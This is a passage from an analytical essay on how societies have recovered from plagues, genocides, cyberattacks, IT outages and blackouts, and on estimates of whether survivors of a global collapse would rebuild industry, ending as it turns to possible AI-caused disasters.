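A plague can return, but it does not react when survivors move to better land or form a new government. An opponent who stays can claim the land, punish revolts and recruit allies among the survivors, and so can turn a temporary weakness into a lasting one. Egypt falls between these cases, since its survivors faced no new conqueror but had existing rulers united enough to deny them the gains that English peasants won.

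### Cambodia and Rwanda

Cambodia and Rwanda show what happens when people within a country kill much of its population, destroy much of its government, and then lose power. They are not natural experiments in the strict sense, because no similar country escaped the same violence by luck.

The Khmer Rouge, a communist movement, ruled Cambodia from 1975 until January 1979, when invading Vietnamese forces drove them from the capital. They emptied the cities, abolished money, closed schools and killed many educated people. By common estimates, at least three quarters of the teachers died or fled, and only a few dozen of about 500 doctors remained. These figures come largely from the government that replaced the Khmer Rouge, which had reason to stress the damage.

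After the Khmer Rouge fell, Cambodia's population, schools and economy recovered at very different speeds. Births rebounded at once, and the population passed its earlier size during the 1980s. Schools reopened within a year, and people with some education taught those who had less. But Cambodians who were of school age under the Khmer Rouge ended up with less schooling than people a few years older or younger, and most never caught up. The economy stayed very poor until the 1990s, then grew by more than 7% a year from 1998 to 2019.

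The delay was partly due to the Khmer Rouge, who kept fighting from the Thai border until the late 1990s. Most Western countries also refused to recognise the new government because Vietnam had installed it, and they gave emergency relief but little help with rebuilding. That changed after a 1991 peace agreement, when the United Nations ran Cambodia's elections and aid began to pay for much of the state's budget.

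In Rwanda, extremists from the Hutu majority killed between 500,000 and 800,000 people in 1994, most of them from the Tutsi minority. About two million others fled the country. Total output fell by half that year. It grew by 35% in 1995, but that brought it to only about two thirds of its 1993 level, which it did not pass until about 2000.

Rwanda's population had regained its earlier size by the census of 2002, helped by Tutsi exiles who came home after decades abroad and Hutu refugees who returned in 1996. The exiles also brought skills and money. Too few judges were left to try more than 100,000 suspects, so the government set up about 12,000 community courts, where elected local people heard the cases. The courts had tried more than a million cases by 2012. Human rights groups criticised the lack of defence lawyers, but a system like this could start before new judges had qualified.

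Foreign aid covered around half of Rwanda's government spending for years after the genocide. Rwanda and Cambodia both had neighbours and donors whose own societies were intact, so we can't tell from their records how either would have done alone. The killers' defeat also mattered. Rwanda's new government controlled nearly all the country within months, and its economy regained lost ground sooner than Cambodia's did.

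### COVID-19

COVID-19 killed roughly 15 to 18 million people in 2020 and 2021, counting all deaths above the normal number. The Black Death killed a share of Europe's population about 200 times as large as the share of the world's population that COVID-19 killed. World output fell by about 3% in 2020 and passed its 2019 level the next year. Hospitals in many countries ran out of beds and staff, and about 70 million more people fell into extreme poverty, but governments, banks, power grids and food supplies kept working almost everywhere. Regulators authorised the first vaccines within a year after the virus's genome was published.

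The COVID-19 pandemic is good evidence that modern institutions can survive a worldwide shock that keeps people at home. Rich countries could borrow enormous sums to support households and firms because lenders expected those countries to recover.

The COVID-19 pandemic is much weaker evidence about how societies would cope with a disease that kills a large share of those it infects, whether it arises naturally or someone engineers it with AI's help. For most people of working age, the chance of dying from a COVID-19 infection was well under 1%, and nurses, lorry drivers and power-station operators mostly kept going to work. Nobody knows how many would do so if the chance were 30%. A vaccine that takes eleven months would also come too late for many of the people needed to make and deliver it. The Black Death crossed most of Europe in about three years, even though it spread only as fast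 as ships and carts.

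## Modern failures of power, computing and skills

During the COVID-19 pandemic, many people stopped going to work, but power grids and computer networks kept running. In several other recent failures, the machines stopped while the people who ran them were unharmed. Engineers restored service within hours or weeks, but usually with help from places the failure had not affected.

### Maersk's surviving server

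On 27 June 2017, a computer virus called NotPetya spread from Ukraine to companies around the world and made their computers unusable. It infected PCs at the Danish shipping company Maersk in more than 120 countries. The virus reached over 60,000 of the company's PCs, according to *Delivering sustainable transformation* by Deloitte, a consultancy that helped with the repairs. Maersk's ships could still sail, but staff could not look up what was in a container or where it had to go.

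Reinstalling PCs was routine, but recovering a database called Active Directory was harder. It records each employee's account and which machines and files that person may use, and without it nobody could log in to the rebuilt network. About 150 servers held copies, according to Andy Greenberg's account in *Wired* (2018). Maersk treated each server as a backup for the rest because they constantly updated one another, but the virus reached nearly all of them at once.

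Maersk had plenty of redundant copies, but they all had the same weakness, and only one survived, in West Africa. Adam Banks, a former Maersk technology executive, says in Infosecurity Magazine's *#Infosec2025* that it was in Lagos, Nigeria, and that the company jet collected the hard drive and the local administrator who had removed it. Greenberg places the server in Ghana and attributes Maersk's quick recovery to an unrelated power cut, which had taken the server offline before the virus arrived.

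Maersk had about 2,000 technology staff. Banks says that 10,000 people from Deloitte and IBM joined them, along with engineers on loan from companies the virus had not infected. Deloitte counts only about 130 of its own staff, so either IBM sent nearly all the rest or Banks's figure is too high.

Maersk's chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, said that staff reinstalled 45,000 PCs and 4,000 servers in ten days, according to SecurityWeek, while Deloitte says that rebuilding all the company's technology took five weeks. Snabe also said that the reinstallation would normally take six months and that the volume of goods Maersk handled fell by only 20% in the meantime, as CIO Dive reported. He had reason to make the recovery sound good, but the company did keep operating. Greenberg describes staff taking bookings through WhatsApp and personal email accounts. The reported loss was about $300 million.

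### The CrowdStrike fault

On 19 July 2024, the American security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that made Windows computers crash as they started up. It hit 8.5 million machines, less than 1% of all Windows devices (Doan and Day, 2024, *The worst IT catastrophe ever*). Many belonged to airlines, hospitals and banks. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. An insurance services company estimated that the outage cost the 500 largest American companies more than $5 billion, CBS News reported.

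CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but most machines that had already crashed did not stay on long enough to download the correction. Someone usually had to restart each one in a special mode and delete a file. Some companies had encrypted their disks and kept the keys on servers that had crashed too.

By 25 July, more than 97% of CrowdStrike's Windows "sensors", the programs its customers run on their computers, were back online. On the same day Delta, the hardest-hit airline, said its operations were back to normal, according to CRN's *CrowdStrike CEO Kurtz*. The share of sensors online reached about 99% by 29 July, and CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024) says the number online normally varies by about 1% from week to week.

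These percentages slightly overstate the recovery, because CrowdStrike measured the number online as a share of all its Windows sensors before the update, including those that never crashed. If a third had crashed, for example, the 3% still offline on 25 July would have been 9% of the crashed machines. The repair was still much easier than Maersk's, because the update destroyed no data and CrowdStrike knew the cause within hours.

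### Restarting a dead power grid

At about 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power. According to the trade publication Digital Substation, Spain lost 25,638 megawatts and Portugal 5,900, and the failure spread in about 90 seconds. A panel of 49 experts investigated, and *28 April 2025 Blackout*, a summary by the association of European grid operators, ENTSO-E, attributes the failure to many interacting factors, including gaps in voltage control. High voltage made power stations disconnect to protect themselves. Some of them had been helping to hold the voltage down, so it rose further and more stations disconnected.

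Restarting a grid from nothing, which engineers call a black start, is difficult because most power stations need electricity to produce electricity. A gas or nuclear plant needs it for pumps, fans and control rooms. Engineers therefore begin with the few stations that can start alone:

1. A hydroelectric station uses a battery or a small diesel generator to open its gates, and falling water turns the turbines.
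2. Operators connect that station to a larger one, which then has the power it needs to start.
3. They reconnect customers a district at a time, keeping demand equal to supply. If they add too many, the current's frequency falls below the European standard of 50 cycles a second and the stations disconnect again. If they add too few, the voltage on long lines can rise too high.
4. Several separate "islands" of working grid grow in this way. Operators join two islands only when their voltage and frequency match and their currents rise and fall together, because a bad match can damage equipment or shut both down.

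Restoring power after a blackout is much easier with a live line from a neighbouring country, because a large grid stays steady while operators reconnect customers. France began supplying power to Spain 11 minutes after the blackout, and Morocco followed at 13:04. ACER's *Expert panel to investigate blackout in Portugal and Spain*, a notice from the European Union's agency for energy regulators, reports that these two links and hydroelectric plants helped restore supply.

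By 15:30, Spain had eight islands (separately powered sections of the grid) running, although some early black starts had failed and some lines had repeatedly disconnected, according to Power Peak Digest. The main grid was fully back in Portugal at 00:22 and in Spain at 04:00, about 12 and 16 hours after the failure. Several people died during the blackout, including a family in north-western Spain poisoned by fumes from a generator. Many mobile phone masts stopped working when their batteries ran out.

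Portugal's only neighbour is Spain, so it had no live grid to connect to until the evening. It began its restart with a dam and a gas-fired plant of its own and still finished before Spain, although its job was smaller because its grid carried less than a quarter as much power. A country can therefore restart without outside power if it has suitable stations and crews who know the procedure.

Both countries also had nearly all their equipment intact, because the power stations disconnected before they were seriously damaged. Equipment would probably also survive a deliberate emergency shutdown, but not an attack or solar storm that burned out large transformers. Manufacturers build these to order and can take two years or more to deliver them. Spain's blackout left capital temporarily idle, whereas the bombing of a city in Solow's model destroys it.

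### AI-assisted cyberattacks in 2026

NotPetya and the CrowdStrike fault were single events, but in autumn 2026 officials began to warn of a more continuous threat. On 3 November, Richard Horne, the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned of an "unprecedented rise" in cyber incidents in the coming months, because AI was helping people to find old software flaws on a huge scale. At that point experts had not yet seen attackers exploit more of these flaws, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026).

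Three weeks later, the NCSC said that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. It said that the attackers were finding familiar kinds of weakness faster and more cheaply, and that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Many organisations have neglected these basics for years, though, so such attacks may still succeed. David Chismon, one of the agency's technology chiefs, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders for now.

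The biggest scare that autumn involved PHP, a free programming language that runs about 70% of websites and web servers. In 2024, a PHP developer found the first signs of a serious flaw, but nobody could show that an attacker could use it. The security team could not agree on a fix because every option had drawbacks, and few people knew that part of the code well enough to work on it. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) calls the delay in fixing the flaw "a structural failure".

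On 11 August 2026, the security firm Calif and the AI company OpenAI separately reported that attackers could use the flaw to take control of a server. The foundation's staff then worked through weekends on a fix, and the largest web hosts got it before the public did. Word leaked on 20 October, two days before the planned release, and PHP published fixes for this flaw and a related one the next day.

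The chief executive of Cloudflare, which protects websites, counted thousands of attempted attacks in the ten hours before the announcement and millions by the following day. Constantin (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* that German, Dutch and Japanese officials had seen none succeed, though Japanese banks and airlines took some services offline as a precaution. Greig (2026) reported in *Hundreds of websites taken offline as concern grows over two PHP vulnerabilities* that operators also took down hundreds of websites.

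Some attacks succeeded later. *5 Latest Updates On PHP2Shell Exploitation* (Alspach, 2026) reports that by 27 October the American cybersecurity agency had confirmed break-ins, but researchers had seen no mass exploitation. *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes an attack by a group with suspected links to China. On 4 November, Ferreira (2026), in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*, used a headline saying that an exploit "ravages servers", a much stronger claim than the other reports support. On 23 November, *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* (Arghire, 2026) reported that a newly found flaw offered attackers a similar way in.

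Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over*, gives three reasons why the feared wave of attacks did not come: the big hosts had the fix early, the flaws were hard to use, and everyone was lucky. A security start-up did build a working attack in less than a day, so the flaws cannot have been very hard for experts to use. By 3 December, Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, was asking whether the industry had overreacted. That is hard to settle, because a prevented disaster looks the same afterwards as one that was never coming. A fair test would compare websites that installed the fix late with similar ones that installed it early.

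PHP is a case of resistance more than recovery, since most websites never stopped working. It also shows how much can depend on very few people, because two thirds of the web relied on a handful of programmers who took two years to agree on a repair.

### Doctors who had worked with AI

Skills can also fade while everything is working well, because people stop practising what a machine does for them. The best-known evidence comes from *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), in which Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four clinics in Poland. Doctors there use a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. At the end of 2021 the clinics introduced an AI system that marks suspicious spots on the screen, and doctors then used it for some examinations and not others, depending on the date.

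The researchers compared examinations without AI in the three months before the system arrived with those in the three months after:

| Examinations | Number | Share in which doctors found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, before the system arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, after it arrived | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI, after it arrived | 734 | 25.3% |

The rate at which the doctors found adenomas unaided fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), though they still found them about four fifths as often as before. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 examinations each, so they were not beginners who had never learned to work unaided.

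The study was not a randomised trial of AI's effect on skill, and it had no comparison clinics that went without AI over the same period, so something else that changed at the same time may explain the result. Workload is one candidate, because the clinics did 1,382 examinations in the later period, 74% more than in the earlier one, and hurried doctors miss more. The AI-assisted rate is also a reason for caution. Earlier trials had generally found that such systems raise detection, but here doctors with AI found adenomas less often than the same doctors had without it a few months before. Either their attention had slipped so far that the AI could not make up for it, or something unrelated to skill, such as a different mix of patients, had lowered all the rates.

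Three months is also too short to show whether the decline would continue, or whether doctors would regain their skill after a few weeks without AI. Budzyń and colleagues' result justifies a better study, but it is weak evidence about how much skill people in general lose by working with AI.

### When too few people practise a skill

The Polish doctors could at least remember working alone, but their successors may never learn to do so. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich modeled this kind of loss in *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004), using Tasmania as his case. Rising seas cut the island off from mainland Australia more than 10,000 years ago, and its population was perhaps 4,000 when Europeans arrived. Over thousands of years, Tasmanians stopped making bone tools and catching scaled fish. They also lacked the nets, barbed spears and fitted clothing that people across the strait used.

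In the model, everyone in a new generation tries to copy the most skilled person in the old one. Most do worse than their teacher, but learners vary, and a few do better. The more people try, the better the best of them is likely to be. The average skill therefore changes in each generation by:

Change in skill = −α + β × (0.577 + ln N)

Here α measures how far a typical learner falls short of the teacher, β measures how much learners vary, and N is the number of learners. Skill improves if the change is positive and declines if it is negative. Setting it to zero gives the smallest group that can maintain the skill:

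Smallest group = e^(α/β − 0.577)

| Difficulty of the skill (α/β) | Smallest group that can maintain it |
|---|---|
| 5 | About 80 people |
| 7 | About 620 people |
| 9 | About 4,500 people |

The skill difficulties here are invented to illustrate the model. A group of 4,000 keeps up the two easier skills and slowly loses the hardest, while a group of 10,000 improves at all three. The decline need not end in complete loss, because a small group may be able to maintain a simpler version of the skill, which is easier to copy.

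N is the number of people who learn a skill from one another, which can be far smaller than the population. By this reasoning, a country of 50 million could lose a craft that only a few hundred people practise, much as Greece lost Linear B when its palace scribes disappeared. It could also lose a skill that millions once had, if machines took over the work and few people still trained in it.

Some archaeologists dispute the Tasmanian case, arguing that giving up fish was sensible because seals and seabirds offered more fat for less work. Dwight Read argued in 2006 that hunter-gatherers make elaborate tools where food is risky to obtain, and that population size has little effect on how elaborate their tools are. In *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016), Vaesen, Collard and colleagues objected to the model itself, because the model's result depends on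 learners being able to identify and copy the best practitioner. If children mostly learn from their parents, a larger population helps much less.

Other studies give the model some support. Kline and Boyd (2010) compared fishing tools in ten Pacific island societies and found that larger populations had more kinds of tools and more complex ones. However, ten societies is a small sample, and larger islands may differ in other ways. Derex, Beugin and colleagues (2013) had groups of two to sixteen people learn to design arrowheads and fishing nets in a computer game, and larger groups kept more of the skill. The experiment avoids the problems of archaeology but lasted hours, whereas the Tasmanian changes took millennia.

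Learners in Henrich's model can only copy a living person, but real learners can also use manuals and videos, which reduce what each generation loses. These help less with skills that depend on feel and judgement, and not at all if the only copy is on a server that nobody can start.

### What was still working each time

In all these failures, people could fall back on older methods because somebody still knew them. Maersk's staff could book cargo by hand, the Polish doctors had trained without AI, and Spanish engineers knew how to restart a grid. The failures were also short or limited. The CrowdStrike fault affected less than 1% of Windows machines, and the Iberian blackout ended before most households ran out of food.

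How long a failure lasts could matter more than how large it is. A hospital with two days of diesel for its generator can get through a 16-hour blackout, but in a two-week blackout it needs more diesel, delivered by lorry drivers whose filling stations have no power to pump fuel. Water treatment, payments and food deliveries depend on each other in similar ways. Because no modern country has lost all of these for months, any estimate of crop yields after a worldwide loss of infrastructure has to come from models.

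None of these failures has tested a workforce that never learned the older method. If an AI system failed in a Polish clinic today, the doctors could go back to working as they did in 2021, though perhaps a little less well. In a clinic where everyone had trained with AI, the doctors would first have to learn to work without it.

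## Estimates of whether survivors of a global collapse would rebuild

Industrial society has never collapsed worldwide, so researchers who ask whether people would recover have to rely on models, rough calculations and judgement. They usually ask in turn whether people would survive the first years, restore farming and states, and then restore industry. Even if people did all this, the new society might be a bad one to live in.

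### The first years

Luisa Rodriguez, who has researched global catastrophes for several organisations, wrote two long online essays on these questions. The first is about survival. By a collapse she means that industrial farming, water, power, transport, telecommunications and government have nearly all stopped worldwide for more than six months. She considers three catastrophes that might cause one:

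| Share of people killed | Survivors | Other damage | Her judgement of extinction within a generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | None | Exceedingly unlikely |
| 90% | 800 million | Major damage to infrastructure, severe change in climate | Very unlikely |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | Extensive damage to infrastructure, temporary change in climate | Fairly unlikely |

Survivors would at first live on supplies left in shops, warehouses and fuel tanks. Rodriguez calls this the "grace period", a term from Lewis Dartnell, who wrote *The Knowledge*, a book about rebuilding civilisation. She estimates that these supplies would feed billions of people for several months to a year. She therefore expects violent competition over them, and guesses that 4 billion survivors would shrink to between 10 and 100 million. So she is optimistic only that humanity would avoid extinction, and even in the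 mildest case she expects nearly everyone to die if civilisation did collapse.

Survivors would need to know how to feed themselves. An interviewee in Nautilus' *The Collapse Is Coming. Will Humanity Adapt?* says that typical Toronto undergraduates, left in a wilderness park a few hours' drive from the city, would be dead within 48 hours. Rodriguez cites the Franklin expedition, in which more than 100 men starved or fell ill in the Arctic, where the Inuit had hunted for thousands of years. But she points out that 1 to 2 billion people are subsistence farmers, and estimates that more than 50 million of them would still have the land, tools and skills to carry on. Other survivors would have knives, lighters, plastic sheets and books. She found that a popular survival handbook contained nearly all the facts that would have saved several lost expeditions, though applying such knowledge, for example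 to hunt a seal, is much harder than reading it.

Her last argument is that survivors would live in many separate groups. Suppose 8 million people survive in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group has a 99% chance of dying out. The chance that all of them die out is 0.99^800, or about 1 in 3,000. This calculation assumes that the groups' fates are independent. If there is a 5% chance of something that would kill every group, such as a disease that travellers carry everywhere, the risk of extinction is at least 5% however many groups there are. Droughts and local feuds are close to independent across groups, but attacks by a hostile AI that remained active would not be.

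Rodriguez calls the essay a first step. She says she spent five to ten hours on whether people could live without modern food, water and power, and one or two hours on conflict. She describes her sources for the food stocks as particularly poor.

### Harvests without electricity or industry

*The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues, 2023) studies one part of the problem in far more detail, namely how much farmers could grow if electricity and industry failed worldwide. It lists four possible causes: nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere, a solar storm, coordinated cyberattacks, and a pandemic so deadly that people stop going to work at power stations.

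The researchers divided the world's cropland into squares about 9 km across. For each of four staple crops, they fitted a statistical model that relates today's yields to nitrogen, pesticides, irrigation, machinery, climate and soil. They then replaced today's inputs with the supplies farmers would have left. In the first year, there is enough diesel for the tractors but only about 12% of the usual nitrogen fertiliser, and electric irrigation pumps do not run. From the second year, fuel, fertiliser and pesticides have run out, and the only nitrogen comes from the manure of draft cattle, with one animal for every five hectares.

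| Crop | Fall in yield in the first year | Fall in yield after that |
|---|---|---|
| Maize | 30% | 48% |
| Rice | 32% | 35% |
| Soybeans | 15% | 42% |
| Wheat | 37% | 48% |

Crop losses are greatest where farming is most industrial. They reach 75% in parts of Central Europe and average about 26% in Africa. World food reserves usually last only four to seven months.

A 48% fall in yield would not necessarily starve half the world, because people could eat much of the maize and soybeans now fed to animals. But the real losses would probably be larger than the model's. Moersdorf and colleagues had no usable data on seeds, and most maize grows from commercial hybrid seed, which gives high yields for only one season. They also left out whether farmers would know how to work with animals, and they assumed that some transport would still run. An earlier study estimated a 60% fall. However, farms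 that use a lot of fertiliser also tend to have better seed, so the model may overstate the effect of fertiliser by including some of the seeds' effect.

Hunger would also depend on trade, because many countries with small harvest losses import much of their grain. Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues (2025), in *Food Trade Disruption After Global Catastrophes*, modelled trade after several disasters. In the scenario where nuclear war blocked sunlight, many countries lost 50–100% of their food imports.

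*Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025) examines the reverse case, in which farming stops and industry survives. The United States does better in that case because its large food reserves give it time to manufacture other kinds of food.

### From foraging back to states

The best-known estimate of how long a full recovery would take comes from Jehn (2024), in *How long until recovery after collapse?* Florian Jehn, who also worked on the crop study, calls his figure an educated guess. He assumes that survivors fall all the way back to hunting and gathering, and adds up three stages:

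| Stage | Typical time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging to settled farming | 2,000 years | How long farming took to become established in the Near East |
| Farming to a complex pre-industrial state | 2,500 years | A growth curve from historical data |
| Pre-industrial state to modern industry | 500 years | The share of workers in farming, which began to fall around 1500 |
| Total | 5,000 years | |

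To get a range, he gave each stage a spread of possible durations, drew one at random for each stage and added them up. Most totals fell between 3,400 and 8,500 years.

The growth curve is the best supported of the three. *The characteristic time scale of cultural evolution* (Wand and Hoyer, 2024) used Seshat, the databank behind the study of 168 crises, to follow social complexity in 23 regions. It treated a sequence such as the Roman Republic and Empire as one continuous history. In most regions complexity rose slowly, then quickly, then levelled off, and the rise took about 2,500 years. However, a region enters such a dataset only if it developed states that left records, so the curve shows how long a rise takes when it happens but helps little in estimating how likely one is.

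The first stage is the least certain. Jehn's evidence for it includes the radiocarbon study's longest population downturn, but recovering from a downturn is not the same as inventing agriculture. People have existed for roughly 300,000 years and farmed for only the last 12,000 or so, so Jehn thinks the invention of farming might be rare. Rodriguez is more hopeful in her second essay. Farming began independently in several parts of the world within a few thousand years of the end of the last glacial period, which suggests that an unstable climate had been the main obstacle. In that case, farming would return quickly if the climate stayed mild.

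Survivors would probably not have to start from foraging. If they kept farming, Jehn's estimate would lose its first stage and fall to 3,000 years. If they also kept states like those of medieval Europe, it would fall to 500. They would have already smelted metal and crops that earlier farmers took thousands of years to breed. Rodriguez gives the example of the precision screw, which took craftsmen 200 to 300 years to perfect, but a survivor who found one in a scrapyard could use it to cut more.

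Even the last 500 years include the time people needed to invent things. China cut the share of its workers in farming from about 80% to 25% in 50 years, because it could adopt technology that other countries already had. Jehn thinks survivors would lack this help and so need the full 500 years. That seems too pessimistic if survivors had engines to take apart and manuals to read, though they would have no foreign engineers to ask.

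Rodriguez counts 2.6 million libraries in the world, about 80,000 of them in countries that have very dry regions and would probably stay out of a nuclear war. Books in those regions could last for centuries. But people have lost skills even when good examples survived. Knowledge of how to make concrete was mostly lost until 1824, although the concrete Pantheon was still standing in Rome. Henrich's model of the Tasmanians also implies that a few thousand survivors might be too few to keep up a difficult craft that they could not learn from books.

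### Whether industry would return

The Industrial Revolution began in Britain and spread from there, so we have only one case to learn from. It may have needed a rare mix of cheap coal, high wages and a culture of invention. Or it may have been bound to happen somewhere, and British machines spread before anyone else could invent their own. Some historians think Rome and China's Song dynasty came close to industrializing. By 1500, the peoples of the Americas had farmed for thousands of years and were not close to doing so.

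Rodriguez turned this uncertainty into numbers. Since industry appeared roughly 10,000 years after farming, she first supposed that a farming world has about a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of industrialising. That gives an average wait of 10,000 years and a 90% range of 500 to 30,000. In a pessimistic version, where Britain was very lucky, the average wait is 90,000 years. She then guessed how much faster or slower things would go the second time:

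| What would be different | Effect on speed |
|---|---|
| Fewer natural resources, but leftover machines and materials | 0.5 to 1.5 times |
| Surviving knowledge | 1.1 to 2 times |
| A healthier, faster-growing population | 1.1 to 3 times |
| Surviving institutions and values | 5 to 10 times |
| Distrust of technology | 0.9 to 1 times |
| All of these multiplied together | 2.7 to 90 times |

Dividing the waits by these figures gives 100 to 3,700 years in the better case and 1,000 to 33,000 years in the pessimistic one. Most of the speed-up comes from institutions and values, a factor Rodriguez calls very speculative. Without it, the better case becomes about 1,100 to 18,000 years.

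Her odds of recovery come from setting this wait against the chance that a natural disaster, such as an asteroid, kills everyone first. If the average wait for industry is T years and the average wait for natural extinction is X years, then

Chance that industry returns first = X / (X + T)

The long survival of our genus, *Homo*, suggests that its yearly risk of natural extinction is probably below 1 in 870,000. At that limit, the chance of avoiding natural extinction is 97% over 30,000 years and 99.99% over 100 years, which are the two ends of her estimate.

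The formula assumes that industry will eventually return if people survive long enough. If there were a 10% chance that something, such as a lack of fuel, permanently prevented this, the chance of recovery could not exceed 90%, however small the risk from asteroids. The serious objections all concern such barriers.

### Coal, ores and scrap

Lewis Dartnell asked in a 2015 essay for the magazine Aeon whether people could restart civilisation without fossil fuels. Summarising the answer on Twitter, the philosopher William MacAskill (2022) said it would "unfortunately" be difficult. Making steel, cement and brick takes a great deal of heat. Britain got it from coal that was easy to reach, and people have since burned much of the most accessible coal.

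MacAskill answers in the *End Notes* to his 2022 book *What We Owe The Future* that surface coal, which miners can reach without deep shafts, still held about 7,800 exajoules of energy in 2010. That is more than the roughly 7,400 exajoules in all the fossil fuel people burned between 1800 and 1980. Rodriguez adds that one American surface mine produced about 100 million tons of coal in 2018, twice as much as all of Britain in 1850.

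This is a strong reply for a collapse that happened soon. It weakens as mining continues and would weaken further after a second collapse. The coal also helps only people who live near it or can ship it. Some countries started to industrialise without much coal. MacAskill names Argentina and Brazil, which relied on hydropower, oil and gas, but they could buy turbines from countries that already made them.

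Charcoal is the usual substitute proposed for coal. *Irrecoverable collapse*, an essay by a critic of the optimists, says nobody has shown that this would be practical. Rodriguez thinks charcoal could replace some of the coal, because it burns hotter and forests regrow. If most of humanity had died and trees had taken over the empty fields, survivors would also have far more woodland per person than the British had in 1800.

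Metals are less of a worry. Miners have used up many of the richest ores, but as Jehn points out, much of that metal is now in cities, already refined. In the 1980s one machinist built a whole metalworking shop from clay, sand, charcoal and scrap. The supply of fertiliser is more disputed. A commenter on Rodriguez's second essay, *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would*, expects phosphate rock to be much scarcer during a rebuild than it was the first time. Rodriguez thinks there is enough for several centuries, which would cover the faster recoveries she considers but not the slower ones.

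### Doubts about a second rise

A reader who commented on Jehn's estimate objected to its assumption that societies tend to move from foraging to industry. The reader argued that some societies have resisted that path, and that industrialization may have been possible only because of fossil fuels, which can be used only once. Rodriguez thought survivors were unlikely to reject technology after it had ruined their world, because every group would have to refuse it for centuries, even though any group that accepted it would gain an advantage.

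Population is a harder problem. If 99% of people died, about 80 million would be left, roughly as many as were alive in 2500 BCE, when Egypt was building pyramids. MacAskill accepts a colleague's warning that this comparison may mislead, because a society may not survive shrinking to a size at which it once thrived, just as a person who was healthy at 20 kg at age six would die if they fell to that weight as an adult. Regaining a population of 8 billion would take about 460 years at 1% annual growth, but about 11,500 years at 0.04%, the average rate between 10,000 BCE and 1700.

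Survivors might never rebuild. *Irrecoverable collapse* relies on two academic papers for its claims that population does not automatically grow and that fewer people produce fewer new ideas. One of them, Alexandrie and Eden's *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?* (2023), uses standard population models to question whether preventing extinction should come so far ahead of preventing smaller disasters. If a population never regrows, a disaster that kills most people also prevents most of the lives that would have followed. The argument is sound within its limits, but a shortage of new ideas matters less for rebuilding what people already know, because survivors who copy a steam engine from a book need far fewer new ideas than the people who invented it.

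Rodriguez herself has become less confident. When she published the second essay, more than two years after writing it in 2019 and 2020, she warned that parts were probably wrong and that permanent stagnation now seemed somewhat more likely to her. Her main reason was climate change, which might make farming harder than it was for the first farmers and keep it that way for hundreds of thousands of years. In a passage quoted in Crooked Timber's *On MacAskill's What We Owe the Future, Part 1* (2022), MacAskill finds it hard to see how warming could lead directly to collapse, because rich countries could adapt and temperate regions would suffer less. Both could be right, since survivors of some other disaster would not have a rich country's means of adapting to warming.

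### What kind of society would return

Survivors could rebuild their industry and still end up with a worse world than ours. *Fruit-picking as an existential risk* argues that writers on this subject rarely define recovery and seldom consider more than its probability. Haydn Belfield, a researcher on global risk, considers what the recovered world might be like in *Collapse, Recovery, and Existential Risk* (2023). In a comment on *What If 99% of Humanity Vanished?*, a summary of MacAskill's argument, he judged both extinction after a collapse and a collapse without recovery to be unlikely. He is also concerned that the recovered world could be worse governed than ours, or at war.

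There is little evidence for or against this. States would probably regain industry at different times, and the first could dominate the others, as European empires did in the nineteenth century. A reader commenting on *Irrecoverable collapse* raised the danger of a worldwide totalitarian government. The author asked in reply why that would be more likely after a recovery than today, since it would need the same advanced technology either way. There are historical examples in both directions. After the Black Death, English peasants gained freedom from their lords, while Egypt's rulers tightened their control.

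MacAskill gives one reason to expect that a rebuilt civilisation would be more likely to collapse than ours. In his example, we are 90% sure that civilisation is sturdy, with a 1% chance of collapse per century at our level of technology, and 10% sure that it is fragile, with a 40% chance. The overall chance of collapse is then about 5%. If a collapse happened, the probability that civilisation is fragile would rise from 10% to 82%, and the chance that a rebuilt civilisation would collapse again would be about 33%. He chose these numbers to illustrate the reasoning, and says that more realistic ones would raise the chance by less. The calculation also leaves out anything the survivors might have learned from the first collapse.

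The most quoted probability in this field is Ord's 1 in 6 chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years, which he gave in AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020). He reached it by judging each danger in turn, and he gave the highest probability, about 1 in 10, to AI. These figures are degrees of belief. The 1 in 6 covers every kind of existential catastrophe, and Ord gives no separate figure for collapse without recovery. His estimate therefore can't be used to check Rodriguez's 97% or more, which is the chance of regaining industry after a collapse, under any kind of government.

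## Disasters caused by AI: how far the evidence applies

By December 2026, AI had not caused a disaster that killed or impoverished people on most continents. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, judges that AI incidents so far have cost relatively little and have mostly harmed the people or firms that caused them. In one of the worse cases, a hacker using AI tools allegedly stole the data of tens of thousands of customers of South Korean banks (Curi, 2026, *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*).

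Curi reports that executives at leading AI companies expect a much worse event, most likely a cyberattack that cuts people off from banks, the internet or even power and water. Many insiders expect a major event within six to twelve months, although OpenAI said that its own exercises do not treat such scenarios as inevitable. These are guesses by well-informed people, and there is no record of similar forecasts to check them against. The evidence about what would happen afterwards comes from past shocks, which resemble some AI disasters more closely than others.

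### Five disasters and their nearest precedents

| Disaster | What it would mainly destroy | Nearest past shock | Where the likeness fails |
|---|---|---|---|
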